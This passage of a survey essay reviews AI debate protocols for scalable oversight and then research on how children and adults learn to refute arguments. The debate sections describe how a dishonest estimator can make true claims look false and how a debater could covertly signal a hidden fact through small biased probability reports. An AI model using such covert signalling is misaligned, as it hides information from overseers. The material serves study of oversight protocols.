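The tolerance is about 1/(600*K*), so errors too small for the judge to catch can shift the final probability by only about 1/600. To measure this finely, the judge needs a number of samples that does not grow with the length of the argument but is large, about 20 million for *K* = 1 by the formula in the proof. Such numbers in proofs are usually not optimized, so a practical version might need far fewer samples.

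Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, point out another drawback, the length of the argument. A debater defending a program would have to document how and why every piece of it works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. This requirement blocks the RSA-2048 lie, because the dishonest debater would have to write out a check of about 10³⁰⁸ possible factors. But it can also block a true answer if an expert knows it from experience and cannot spell out every step.

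### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover-estimator debate, which does not require a complete argument. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true, instead of having to find the false step. Alice, the prover, has to show where his estimates are wrong. If neither debater can locate the flaw, Bob wins.

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob estimates the probability that it is. Alice receives a small reward that is more likely the closer Bob's estimate is to her answer.
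2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She also breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. These probabilities imply a new probability for the main claim. If it differs from Bob's earlier estimate, Alice gains in proportion to the difference when she named the right direction, and loses in proportion when she named the wrong one.
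5. Alice chooses a subclaim that she thinks Bob has misjudged, and it becomes the main claim of the next round.
6. In the last round, human judgment takes the place of Bob's new probabilities. Whatever Alice gains over the debate, Bob loses.

Suppose Alice makes a false claim and supports it with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false. Neither debater knows which. Bob says that one of the ten is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. Her average gain is zero, so Bob has defended himself against an obfuscated argument without finding its flaw.

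Suppose instead that all ten subclaims are true and Alice knows it, but Bob gives the same estimates. Alice gains 0.1 every time. With 1,000 subclaims, Bob could express the same doubt about the main claim by giving each subclaim a 99.9% chance of being true, and Alice would gain only 0.001. A dishonest estimator can therefore make a true claim look false by expressing a little doubt about each of its many parts.

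Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require Alice's arguments to be stable. An argument has stability ρ if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. When all *q* subclaims have to be true, ρ equals *q*. If a conclusion rests on a majority of studies and two-thirds of them favor it, ρ is only 4, however many studies there are. Rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, so an honest Alice who finally exposes Bob's error gains more than she lost in earlier rounds.

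The main theorem covers both an honest Alice and a dishonest one. In a debate with *d* levels of subclaims, an Alice who answers correctly, knows the answers to her subclaims and uses stable arguments earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average, whatever Bob does. Conversely, for any strategy Alice might use, Bob has one that limits her average earnings to

(her share of correct answers) / ρ^(*d*+1) + η,

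where η is an error that Bob can shrink by computing more. Alice therefore earns the most by answering correctly. The second part holds even if her arguments are unstable. Stability protects true claims, and when Alice has only a fragile argument for a true claim, the protocol may reject it. This makes lies easier to resist but some true answers harder to support.

With ρ = 4 and five levels, the guaranteed reward is 1/4,096. A related theorem shows that Alice answers more than 95% of questions correctly at equilibrium, but in this example it requires that stability fail on at most about one question in 410,000. The same limit applies to questions where Alice does not know the answers to her subclaims.

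Bob's task may also be harder than it sounds. The bound on his computation contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), which is about a billion for ten subclaims, so the protocol suits arguments that split into very few parts at a time. The proof also shows only that good estimates exist, not that training would produce an estimator that makes them. It constructs the estimates by correcting Bob wherever Alice could systematically beat him, but each correction uses the true answers, which nobody could compute in practice. In a revision dated July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in the theorem caused by their earlier definition of stability.

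### The cost of a fragile argument

Li and colleagues handle the same stable problems with a protocol closer to ordinary refutation. Alice splits her claim into subclaims. Bob then either wins the debate by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors in them, or picks a subclaim to dispute next. If the argument is stable enough, he can calculate how often to pick each subclaim so that he has at least a 1/ρ chance of choosing a false one, even if he doesn't know which are false.

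Over *d* levels, Bob's chance of reaching a false claim that the judge can check is at least 1/ρ^*d*. Suppose each claim rests on a two-thirds majority of 99 papers, and the debate has five levels. Bob succeeds at least once in 1,024 attempts on average, while the full argument contains about 9.5 billion claims at the lowest level. If the debate is repeated enough times, he will almost certainly catch the lie.

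This protocol gives a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate. It works on each question instead of on average, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy may depend on how Alice lies.

Li and colleagues also prove that if debaters can learn about human judgment only by asking for answers, no protocol can find the flaw with substantially fewer questions than the order of ρ^*d*. For a chain in which every step must hold, this is no better than searching the whole argument. To do better, debaters would need to know something about how human judgments relate to one another.

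The judge's work is much less of an obstacle. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the judge needs to read at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits to locate and check an alleged error in a computation of *s* elementary steps. For 1,024 steps, the judge reads ten bits to learn which step Bob disputes and three more to see its result and its two inputs. For any problem that polynomial-length debates can settle, the number of bits the judge needs to read grows at most logarithmically with the length of the question. Bob still has to find the error before he can point to it, though, and these results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the results hold without it.

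### Whether one prover could replace a debate

For some problems, a judge doesn't need anyone to find the flaw. A single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any PSPACE problem. The prover and judge rewrite the question as equations between polynomials, turning "*x* and *y*" into *xy*, for example, and the judge tests the equations at random points. Two different polynomials of degree 10 agree at no more than 10 points, so a single error shows up at nearly every point the judge might test. If the judge picks one of a million points, a false equation fails the test at least 99.999% of the time.

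This doesn't work when steps depend on human judgment. A person can say whether a contract clause is fair, but the judge cannot turn that judgment into a formula where "yes" is 1 and then evaluate it at 17. Theorists model human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how it works. A result "relativizes" if it remains true when everyone has access to the same oracle. The single-prover result does not relativize, but the PSPACE result for debate does, because the debaters only choose statements and the judge can consult the oracle at the end. This is an argument for having an opponent, though it doesn't apply when the judge is a program whose workings everyone can inspect.

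*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) tries to do without the opponent because debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. As Li and colleagues explain, its protocols can use an oracle if the computation tolerates errors in a small fraction of the oracle's answers, or if those answers follow a simple algebraic pattern. Nobody has shown that human judgments follow such a pattern. The tolerance for errors is a special case of the stability that Li and colleagues require, so removing the opponent does not solve the problem of fragile arguments.

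### True statements that leave nothing to refute

These protocols are all meant to catch false claims, but a debater may also influence the judge by choosing which true things to say. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* presents a model in which selectively chosen facts could lead the judge to a wrong answer. Holland and colleagues study a case where the judge reaches the right answer but learns something else along the way.

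Suppose a buyer asks whether a used car is safe to drive, and it is. The seller can support this answer with many different facts. The seller can also dwell on the regular service visits to suggest that the car has had only one careful owner. Barnes and Christiano's rule against misleading implications would not prevent this, because it lets debaters dispute which answer the facts favor, and here the facts favor the correct one.

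Holland and colleagues work out a version of this for doubly-efficient debate. Alice wants to signal a hidden yes-or-no fact unrelated to the question. The rules require her probabilities to be accurate only within the tolerance, so she reports each one slightly too high to signal "yes" or slightly too low to signal "no." Small shifts do not change who wins, and if Bob stops the debate, the judge accepts her estimate and Bob loses. Each report reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds and roughly to the square of the shift, until the judge's record fully reveals the hidden fact.

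The result applies to a mathematical model and concerns what a judge could infer from the debate, not what a person would notice or believe. Holland and colleagues suggest checking Alice's estimates over a moving window of rounds, so that Bob can object when they keep erring in the same direction, even if each is acceptable by itself. This narrows the range of shifts that go unpunished but gives the judge more work, and the debate may still reveal other information.

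## The order in which children learn to support and to refute

A debater who could find the flaw in an opponent's argument may never look for it. Proofs about debate rule this out by assuming that each side knows it has to attack the other's claims and does so as well as it can. People have to learn to attack an opponent's claims. Children give reasons for their own proposals before they reliably object to anyone else's, and young teenagers often don't respond to an opponent's argument, even though they can when an adult asks them to.

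The ability to refute is being able to find and state a successful objection, while the disposition to refute is the tendency to try without a prompt. Counting refutations in free conversation cannot tell them apart. Suppose one group of pupils tries to refute a quarter of the arguments they hear and succeeds in four out of five attempts, so they refute 20% of the arguments. A second group that tries every time but succeeds only one time in five also refutes 20%. An instruction to attack every argument would raise the first group's rate to 80% and leave the second group's rate at 20%.

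### Objecting to a playmate's reason

Children respond to other people's reasons very early. Köymen, O'Madagain and colleagues cite evidence in *Young Children's Ability to Produce Valid and Relevant Counter-Arguments* that two-year-olds trust speakers who back up a claim with information more than speakers who repeat themselves. Three-year-olds find a claim more convincing if it rests on what somebody saw than on what somebody wishes. Preschoolers also justify their own proposals to win over a partner. Rapanta, Macagno and Jenset treat it as well established that very young children can both argue and counterargue, though they add that this does not amount to mastery.

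Köymen and colleagues tested whether preschoolers can object to a reason that sounds good. They put 64 three-year-olds and 64 five-year-olds, all German speakers, into same-age pairs. In one puzzle, a girl has to go to school in the rain, and one of two locked boxes contains the thing she needs. The experimenter tells the first child privately that the yellow box contains an umbrella. The second child learns that the orange box contains a raincoat, that the girl's umbrella is broken, and that her boots have polka dots. If the first child proposes the yellow box because it has an umbrella, the second child can refute the proposal by saying that the umbrella is broken.

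Each pair also did a control puzzle, in which the second child had no good objection. In the rain version, the second child hears the same facts, but the first child's box contains the boots. The broken umbrella is now irrelevant, and polka dots do not stop boots from keeping out the rain. A child who repeats what the experimenter said, or who remembers bad news better than other news, would mention the broken umbrella in both puzzles.

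In the pairs where the first child gave the expected reason, 4 of 16 three-year-olds and 18 of 23 five-year-olds raised the valid objection. The five-year-olds were also selective. Only 2 of the 23 made the false objection in the control puzzle, which was that the boots had polka dots or, in a version about a hungry bear, that the apples were sliced. However, 5 mentioned the broken umbrella or spoiled honey when it was irrelevant.

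The same game allows a rough comparison between supporting and refuting. Of the 32 three-year-olds who had a reason to offer for their own box, 16 offered it, twice the rate at which their partners raised the valid objection. Among five-year-olds, 23 of 32 offered the reason and 18 of 23 raised the objection, so there was no sign that refuting lagged behind supporting. The groups are small, and the child with the objection had the harder task, which was to remember three facts and pick out the one that mattered.

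Pairs of children usually chose the right box when the second child raised a valid objection. Three-year-olds chose correctly in 3 of the 4 cases with such an objection and in 9 of the 28 without one. Five-year-olds did so in 17 of 18 cases with one and 11 of 14 without. Some of this difference may arise because abler children are better at both objecting and choosing.

### What brief training changed

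Köymen and colleagues then trained a new group of 64 three-year-olds with three short puzzles. In one, a girl wants to draw, and a puppet objects to both of her options, the marker because it has a white cap and the pencil because it has no tip. With half of the children, the experimenter discussed each objection ("Can she still draw with it?"). The other half heard the same objections but talked about something else, such as whether they liked drawing.

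Afterwards, 22 of the 32 children who had discussed the objections refuted a partner's proposal in the original puzzles, as did 17 of the 32 who had only heard them and 4 of the 16 untrained children. Only the first group did statistically significantly better than the untrained children, and the two trained groups did not differ significantly from each other. The trained children also played with an adult instead of another child, but Köymen and colleagues doubt that this explains the improvement, because other studies have found that children reason in more sophisticated ways with peers than with adults.

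The children probably learned the purpose of an objection, since three puzzles about pencils and ice cream could not have taught them anything about umbrellas. Many three-year-olds probably already had most of what they needed to object.

The experimenter gave the children the refuting fact, so the experiment tests whether they use a refutation, not whether they can find one. Even the untrained children had practiced on a puzzle in which milk had gone bad, and the experimenter mentioned the bad milk if they didn't. Objections were also unusually welcome because they helped both children, who wanted the right box and had no opinion to defend.

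Slightly older children may still object without responding to what a partner has said. According to Köymen and colleagues, a 2018 study by Domberg, Köymen and Tomasello showed that seven-year-olds can argue against a course of action, but did not necessarily do so in answer to a peer's argument. A child can oppose a friend's proposal to get a rabbit by saying that rabbits bite, without answering the friend's point that rabbits are cheap to feed.

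### Teenagers and adults on capital punishment

By early adolescence, children can hold a long conversation about a public issue, so researchers can observe how they respond to an opponent's reasons when nobody points out the flaw for them. In *The Development of Argumentive Discourse Skill*, Felton and Kuhn (2001) compared 33 seventh- and eighth-graders with 31 community college students from the same low-income city population. Each person discussed capital punishment with five different partners, about a week apart. Felton and Kuhn then gave every utterance one of 25 codes, based on how it responded to the previous one. Two independent raters agreed on 87% of the codes.

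The table gives the share of utterances of several kinds when the partners disagreed.

| What the speaker does | Teenagers | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifies their own argument | 29.6% | 23.2% |
| Criticizes what the partner just said | 8.5% | 20.4% |
| Disagrees and offers a different argument | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| Restates what the partner said | 1.1% | 3.4% |
| Asks the partner to clarify | 7.9% | 9.8% |
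| Asks the partner to decide a particular case | 8.3% | 3.1% |
| Asks the partner's position | 2.9% | 1.1% |

Teenagers clarified their own arguments about three and a half times as often as they criticized their partner's, while adults did both about equally often. Clarifying an argument is not quite the same as supporting it, and Felton and Kuhn suspect that teenagers clarified more only because they asked each other more questions. It is harder to dismiss the difference in how often teenagers and adults criticized their partner's arguments.

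Teenagers did challenge each other, but often without addressing their partner's reasons. In one exchange, a girl asked whether a robber who accidentally shot bystanders while escaping should get the death penalty, and her partner said yes. The girl then asked what should happen if he was sorry. Her partner changed her answer to a long prison sentence, although neither girl had discussed any argument for or against the death penalty.

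Felton and Kuhn distinguish between undermining a person's position and undermining their argument. Someone who wants to undermine a position may believe that presenting a better case for their own side is enough. So a teenager who ignores the opponent's reasons may still be trying hard to win.

Adults were more likely than teenagers to plan an attack over several turns. In one such sequence, which Felton and Kuhn call a corner, the speaker asks the partner to clarify a point or restates it, waits for the reply, and then criticizes the reply. One man got his partner to accept that only repeat offenders should be executed, then pointed out that the only way to identify them was to wait for them to kill again. Adults averaged 1.27 corners and 5.02 rebuttals, while teenagers averaged 0.21 and 1.07. Adults also talked for longer, about 15 minutes against 10, but per minute they still made roughly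 four times as many corners and three times as many rebuttals. Teenagers made fewer rebuttals partly because they rarely criticized each other and so had little to rebut.

### Why the teenagers criticized less

The instructions may have discouraged attacks, because the investigator asked partners who disagreed to try to reach a consensus. But the adults had the same instructions and criticized each other more than twice as often, so the request cannot explain the age difference by itself. The teenagers may have taken it more literally. They may also have known less about capital punishment, which would have made mistakes harder to spot. Felton and Kuhn cite earlier researchers who attributed many apparent age differences in argument to knowledge rather than reasoning.

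Criticism made up 20.4% of adults' utterances when their partner disagreed with them and 6.0% when their partner agreed. The share of adults' utterances that built on what the partner had said was more than twice as high when the partner agreed. Teenagers criticized at almost the same rate in both settings, 8.5% with a partner who disagreed and 8.4% with one who agreed. Lack of knowledge or skill could keep both rates low, but teenagers who criticized to weaken the other side's case would have less reason to do so with someone who agreed. The similar rates suggest that many of these teenagers did not see weakening an opponent's argument as the purpose of the conversation, though the comparison rests on only 23 conversations between teenagers who agreed.

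### What teenagers can do when asked

In *Coordinating own and other perspectives in argument* (2007), Deanna Kuhn and Wadiya Udell looked for the source of the difficulty through a series of studies that removed the demands of conversation, where a speaker has to listen to a partner and prepare a reply at the same time. Young adolescents were still less able than adults to keep both positions in mind, so those demands could not fully explain the difficulty.

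Kuhn and Udell found that the adolescents neglected the opposing position both when the task limited their choices and when they could answer freely, but could address it when explicitly asked to. Kuhn, Goh and colleagues (2008) later reported in *Arguing on the Computer* that adolescents given such instructions could even generate an argument against the other side's argument. Kuhn and colleagues infer that the main challenge may be recognizing the need to address the opposing position, rather than addressing it.

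This is the most direct evidence for a gap between ability and disposition, but it is limited because arguing against a position is easier than refuting it. A pupil who replies to "expulsion protects the other students" with "expulsion is mean" has responded to the opposing argument without showing that anything is wrong with it.

Kuhn and Udell also think that adolescents need to learn why the opposing position matters to an argument. A pupil who thinks an argument is a collection of good reasons for their own view may see no need to examine anyone else's. If told to reply to the other side, the pupil may do so that time but not the next.

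### Learning by arguing with classmates

If the difficulty is mostly disposition, practice against real opponents might help even when nobody teaches pupils how to argue. According to Kuhn and colleagues, several earlier studies, including Kuhn and Udell's *The Development of Argument Skills* (2003), found that people argued more skillfully after repeated dialogues with a series of peers.

Kuhn and colleagues' 2008 program lasted a school year and involved 28 sixth-graders. They worked in pairs and argued by instant messaging with pairs on the other side. They were told to convince their opponents, whereas pupils in Felton and Kuhn's study were told to seek agreement. They first argued about whether a family newly arrived from Greece could teach their 11-year-old son at home or had to send him to the town school, and then about two other school issues.

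Because the dialogues took place by messaging, pupils had a written record of each one. In separate sessions, they reviewed these transcripts using one of two worksheets. They used one to examine an opposing argument and their own counterargument, and the other to examine an opponent's counterargument and their own rebuttal. On both, they considered what a better reply might have been. At the end of each topic, the class held a final debate in which half of each side specialized in defending its own arguments and half in attacking the opponents'. The researchers then displayed a map of the debate, marked each move as effective, ineffective or neutral, and declared a winner.

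The adults gave no direct instruction in argument beyond an occasional reminder to criticize ideas and not people. But as the year went on, the pupils made more strategic moves and more comments about the argument itself that showed some grasp of its goals. The strategic gains remained when each pupil argued without a partner. All 28 pupils took part in the program, so some of the improvement may have come from a year of ordinary schooling.

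A longer test of this approach, at an urban middle school in the United States, had a comparison group. For three years, two classes debated social issues by online chat, while a third class discussed similar issues with a teacher and wrote 14 essays a year instead of four. The researchers then looked at essays that all the pupils wrote alone, on whether experienced teachers should earn more than new ones. With no opponent to remind them, the pupils had to raise the other side's view themselves.

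By the end of the second year, the pupils who had debated included more criticisms of the opposing plan in their essays than the comparison pupils did, and this was still true at the end of the third. Extra practice in writing essays had not produced the same change. Points against a pupil's own side, such as a weakness in the favored plan or a merit in the other one, did not appear in any essay until the end of the third year.

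### Attacking a conclusion and attacking the reasons for it

Counterarguments differ in what they attack, and counting them all together hides this. In *Argumentation Theory in Education Studies*, Macagno, Mayweg-Paus and Kuhn (2014) tried to define what makes one argumentative strategy deeper than another, and proposed separate coding schemes for a dialogue's structure and content. In *Developing Argumentation Strategies in Electronic Dialogs*, Mayweg-Paus, Macagno and Kuhn (2015) then tested whether pupils learn deeper strategies from a skilled opponent.

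Suppose a pupil says that two disruptive students should be expelled because they treated their warnings as a game. Mayweg-Paus and colleagues would distinguish three replies.

- "They could do community service" proposes an alternative and ignores the argument.
- "They would have no other school to go to" attacks the conclusion by pointing to a bad consequence.
- "How do you know they treated the warnings as a game?" attacks a premise.

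Mayweg-Paus and colleagues call the last kind of reply an underminer. Underminers also include attacks on the step from premises to conclusion, such as "just because he's misbehaving doesn't mean he can't learn." An opponent can accept either of the first two replies and still think the original reason was good, but a successful underminer removes that reason.

The participants were 54 pupils aged 11 to 13 who were already taking a course in argument. They worked in 27 pairs, and each pair held six online dialogues on one topic. For some pairs, an adult secretly took the place of the opposing pupils in the second, fourth and sixth dialogues. The adult, a PhD student, was told to weaken the pupils' arguments as effectively as possible, and more than half of what the adult wrote consisted of underminers. The researchers compared the third and fifth dialogues, in which every pair argued with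 other pupils.

| Opponents in the even-numbered dialogues | Kind of counterargument | Third dialogue | Fifth dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Underminers | 22% | 46% |
| Expert | Other counterarguments | 42% | 27% |
| Pupils | Underminers | 16% | 21% |
| Pupils | Other counterarguments | 55% | 52% |

By the fifth dialogue, counterarguments of all kinds made up 73% of what both groups wrote. Arguing with an expert seems to have changed what the pupils attacked more than how often they attacked. The change also came quickly. These pupils had already met the expert once before the third dialogue, so they had only one more meeting, of about 25 minutes, between the two measurements.

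The result is fragile. The difference between the groups' changes was at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05), and the paper gives both 16 and 11 as the number of pairs that argued with the expert. The researchers did not test how long the effect lasted or whether it carried over to other topics. Pupils may also have copied the form of the expert's questions without the thinking behind them. Anyone can answer any claim with "How do you know?", and the coding recorded the kind of attack a pupil made but not its quality.

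Even so, the pupils in this study counterargued in about two-thirds of their utterances, even in the third dialogue, compared with roughly 10% for Felton and Kuhn's teenagers, who were about the same age. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Felton and Kuhn coded speech between individuals seeking consensus, while this study coded messages between pairs who had practiced arguing for months. But the difference is so large that the low rate in 2001 is unlikely to reflect a fixed limit on what children of that age can do.

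### Ability, attention and goals

In these studies, children learn to support claims before they learn to refute them, but the lag depends heavily on the task. It has mostly gone by the age of five when children face a simple choice and already know the refuting fact, though it is still large at 13 when they have to decide for themselves that an opponent's reasons need an answer. Pupils attack premises less often than they make other counterarguments until they meet someone who attacks premises. This order comes from comparing different children on different tasks, since none of the researchers followed the same children from preschool into their teens.

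The limited-ability explanation is most plausible for the three-year-olds. Köymen and colleagues point out that children's understanding of other people's beliefs improves markedly around age four, and a child who struggles to understand why a partner believes something will also struggle to object to the reason. But a few minutes of training made a large difference even for the three-year-olds.

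For teenagers, the evidence points more to attention and goals. They can address the opposing side when asked, and practice with classmates changes what they do without any lessons in technique. It is harder to say whether attention or goals matter more. A pupil may forget the opponent's argument while preparing their own, or may remember it and see no need to answer. A request to address the other side deals with both problems, because it directs the pupil's attention and indicates what the task requires. The 2008 program also dealt with both, since its worksheets drew attention to the opponents' arguments and the scoring at the end rewarded successful attacks. Teenagers criticized allies and opponents at the same rate, which suggests that goals matter more, since a teenager could remember what a partner said without knowing when to attack it.

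Ability may still limit teenagers when the flaw is hard to find. Questions about capital punishment and school expulsion have no agreed right answer, so researchers could record that a pupil attacked an argument but not whether the argument was wrong. Köymen and colleagues' puzzles do have right answers, but the experimenter supplied the flaw. Neither kind of study measures how often a child can find a real mistake in an argument without help.

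A stronger tendency to attack could also produce more false objections. Of these studies, only the preschool experiment checked for this, and its results are encouraging. After training, none of the 64 three-year-olds objected to the boots' polka dots or the sliced apples, and only three brought up the broken umbrella or spoiled honey when it was irrelevant. But the training had contrasted good objections with bad ones. Programs that reward teenagers for challenging each other on questions without a known answer might have a different effect.

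## How adults attack other people's arguments and their own

In Felton and Kuhn's study, community college students arguing with an opponent criticized the opponent's arguments about as often as they clarified their own. But adults who think about an issue alone mostly leave out the other side, and they hold their own arguments to a lower standard than other people's. Someone who is good at attacking other people's claims can therefore still be poor at attacking their own.

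### Kuhn's interviews

For *The Skills of Argument* (1991), Deanna Kuhn interviewed 160 people aged 14 to 69. She asked them why released prisoners return to crime, why children fail in school, and what causes unemployment. The sample had equal numbers of men and women, and half had been to college or, if they were teenagers, were headed there.

Baron (1992), in *The Skills of Argument by Deanna Kuhn*, lists the questions Kuhn asked in her interviews. Each person named a cause and gave evidence for it. Kuhn then asked what someone who disagreed might say to show the person was wrong, and what that critic might consider the main cause. Finally, she asked how the person could show the critic's theory was wrong. Kuhn called this last answer a rebuttal, although it attacks a rival theory instead of answering an objection.

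About half of the answers of each kind were successful, but few people succeeded every time. *Differentiating Theories from Evidence* (Barchfeld and Sodian, 2009) reports that only about a third consistently produced a counterargument to their own theory or to a rival one. When supporting their theories, only 16% consistently gave genuine evidence, meaning evidence that bore on whether the theory was correct and did more than describe how the cause works. About 30% gave an example that only illustrated the theory. Kuhn scored evidence and counterarguments by different standards, so the figures cannot show which task is harder, but they do not suggest that adults are good at supporting claims and bad only at refuting them.

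Whose theory was under attack mattered more. People were more likely to argue successfully against a rival theory than against their own. Some of their successful attacks would also have worked against their own theory, but they didn't notice. For example, a person who blames school failure on family problems might reject poor teaching as the cause because some children fail with good teachers. The same objection applies to family problems, since some children from happy families also fail.

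Many people never attempted a counterargument. Some denied that anyone would disagree with them, and others said no argument could change their mind. One said "you can't prove an opinion to be wrong." Only 14% of the college group and 5% of the others thought views could be compared on their merits even when nobody can be certain. Kuhn argues that people have to see the point of argument before they will engage in it, and someone who thinks every opinion is equally valid has little reason to look for a flaw in one.

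Kuhn also interviewed five teachers and five parole officers, who did no better on the topics they knew from work. But five graduate students in philosophy answered every question successfully. College-educated people succeeded about 25 percentage points more often than others on each kind of answer.

Baron admired Kuhn's study but thought the interview pushed people to commit to a theory, because it assumed they had one and asked how they knew it was true. Some answers that Kuhn counted as failures were also good answers to a slightly different question. Other researchers got better results with a different task. Barchfeld and Sodian report that when Brem and Rips asked people to imagine the strongest evidence anyone could offer for a theory, 68% described genuine evidence.

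### Myside bias and intelligence

Kuhn's interviews showed signs of myside bias, the tendency to produce and accept arguments for one's own position more readily than arguments against it. At the end of the interview, she showed people a report on 25 prisoners or pupils. It had no comparison group, and three experts had each found evidence for a different cause. Although the report was inconclusive, most people said it supported their own theory.

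David Perkins had found a similar bias in 1985, in people ranging from the first year of high school to the fourth year of graduate school. He chose public issues that had good arguments on both sides and required only common knowledge, and he encouraged people to be thorough. Perkins (2019) recalls in *Learning to reason* that their arguments were still short and neglected the side they had not taken. Education made very little difference, with each year adding about a tenth of a line of argument.

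People with higher IQ scores generally did better in the 1985 study, but they were somewhat more biased in Perkins's later experiments. Other researchers have found the bias in nearly everyone, whatever their general intelligence or open-mindedness.

These results are compatible, because a fuller argument can also be more one-sided. Suppose one person thinks of three points for their view and one against it, while another thinks of eight for and two against. The second person has more points on both sides, but only 20% of their points go against their own view, compared with 25% of the first person's. A more capable arguer may therefore be harder to answer without being any more self-critical.

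### Asking people for the other side

In 2005, Nussbaum and Kardash had undergraduates write opinion essays under different instructions. Students asked to include counterarguments and rebuttals wrote more of them than students told only to give their opinion. Students told to persuade the reader included fewer counterarguments. Many students evidently could think of objections but left them out because they expected that mentioning any would weaken their case.

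Goals also affect how younger students write. *Do Goals Affect the Structure of Students' Argumentative Writing Strategies?* compared a general goal with a more elaborate one. Students with the elaborate goal wrote essays that were more persuasive and responded more to other points of view.

When Perkins pressed people to develop their arguments further, without suggesting any content, they did so far more than they had unprompted. He concludes that people are not reasoning near the limits of their ability. He also designed a course of 16 lessons, each about an hour long, in which high school students practiced giving reasons against their own position. The course had a particularly large effect on how much attention they paid to the other side.

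These studies suggest that adults, like the adolescents Kuhn studied, often raise no objections because they don't try to, rather than because they can't think of any. But raising an objection is not the same as refuting a claim. A debater rewarded for winning, much like the students who were told to persuade, also has a reason to keep quiet about weaknesses in their own case.

### The argumentative theory of reasoning

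In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that this one-sidedness is part of how reasoning is supposed to work. They explain that people depend on what others tell them but risk being misled. Reasoning helps speakers convince listeners who would not simply trust them, and helps listeners decide which arguments to accept. They propose that reasoning evolved mainly for this exchange, rather than for solitary thought.

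They expect people to behave differently as speakers and as listeners. A speaker who wants to convince someone should look for arguments for their own claim and against opposing claims, while a listener who wants to be well informed should try to tell good arguments from bad ones. On this view, a person who fails to criticize their own argument may still be able to criticize the same argument when someone else makes it.

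Some of the evidence comes from a puzzle called the Wason selection task. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would refute the rule. Many people choose the 4, which cannot refute it. About 10% of people solve the puzzle alone, while groups that discuss it have reached about 80%.

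Dawson and colleagues replaced the rule about vowels with a stereotype about a group of people. When the stereotype was negative and the participants belonged to the group, more than half chose the right cards, compared with fewer than 20% in every other condition. The logic was the same throughout, so wanting the claim to be false seems to have helped people find the evidence that could refute it.

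In another task, people try to discover a rule about sets of three numbers by proposing examples. Fewer than one in ten manage to test their own hypothesis by trying to disprove it, even when told to. More people try this when they think the hypothesis came from someone else.

Mercier and Sperber interpret Kuhn's interviews in the same way. Her interviewer never challenged a weak argument, so people had no reason to offer a better one. In a later study by Kuhn and colleagues, mock jurors reached a verdict and then heard a different one, and nearly all could argue against it.

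### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) had people judge their own arguments without knowing it. This ruled out the possibility that people criticize others more than themselves simply because others' arguments are worse. The first experiment was conducted online.

1. Participants solved five logic puzzles, choosing one of five answers to each and explaining their choice.
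2. They saw each puzzle again, with a reminder of their own answer and an answer and explanation from "another participant." They could then change their answer.
3. On the fourth puzzle, the researchers switched the two. The other participant's answer and explanation were really the person's own, and the reminder showed an answer the person had not given.
4. At the end, the researchers described the switch and asked whether participants had noticed it. They based their main results on those who had not.

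The false reminder showed the correct answer to participants who had originally been wrong, and the most common wrong answer to those who had been right. Participants who kept the answer it showed were rejecting their own argument.

The second experiment began with an extra step in which participants gave a quick, intuitive answer to each puzzle before explaining it.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
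|---|---|---|
| Participants | 237 | 174 |
| Said they had noticed the switch | 53% | 46% |
| Rejected their own argument | 56% | 58% |
| Rejected it when their answer had been wrong | 66% | 69% |
| Rejected it when their answer had been right | 41% | 43% |

The extra step shows how little people had checked their arguments while writing them. When participants explained their quick answers, they abandoned 17% of the wrong ones and 13% of the right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But when those who missed the switch judged the same explanations, thinking they were someone else's, they were much more likely to reject explanations for wrong answers than for right ones. The share of this group with the right answer rose from 43% to 64%.

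About half of the participants noticed the switch, and they were more likely to have solved the puzzle correctly. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* suggests that some of the others may not have been paying much attention. Inattention could reasonably explain the overall rejection rate, since a person choosing between the two answers at random would reject their own argument half the time. It does not explain why people rejected arguments for wrong answers about 25 percentage points more often than arguments for right ones.

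The switch also changed two things at once, because participants thought both that the argument was someone else's and that they disagreed with its conclusion. Trouche and colleagues believe disagreement is what matters, and that people are just as lenient toward others' arguments when they agree with them. Consistent with this, Mercier and Sperber (2019) report that people who received equally strong arguments from highly trusted and highly distrusted sources did not seem to judge them differently.

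### Objections to the theory

In a commentary published with Mercier and Sperber's 2011 paper, Kuhn objects that they describe how people usually argue and neglect how people can learn to argue. She points to her pupils' essays, which improved after months of debating classmates. Mercier and Sperber reply that much of the research on training measures knowledge about arguments, such as the ability to recognize their parts. They compare this to knowledge of grammar, since people can speak a language fluently without knowing what a verb is. Their reply is less convincing for the essays by Kuhn's pupils, who addressed the strengths and weaknesses of both sides.

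Christopher Wolfe objects that the bias does not depend on having an opinion to defend. He and Anne Britt assigned people to write for or against an unpopular proposal and gave them access to texts on both sides. The writers looked up texts on both sides, but their essays were as one-sided when they disagreed with the assigned position as when they agreed with it. Wolfe adds that one-sided essays are less convincing than essays that mention opposing points and answer them, which counts against the idea that the bias helps people persuade. Mercier and Sperber reply that these writers had the arguments in front of them and did not have to invent any against their own view. They think the essays reflect a belief that it is better to present only one side. They also think that writing essays is not a basic argumentative skill.

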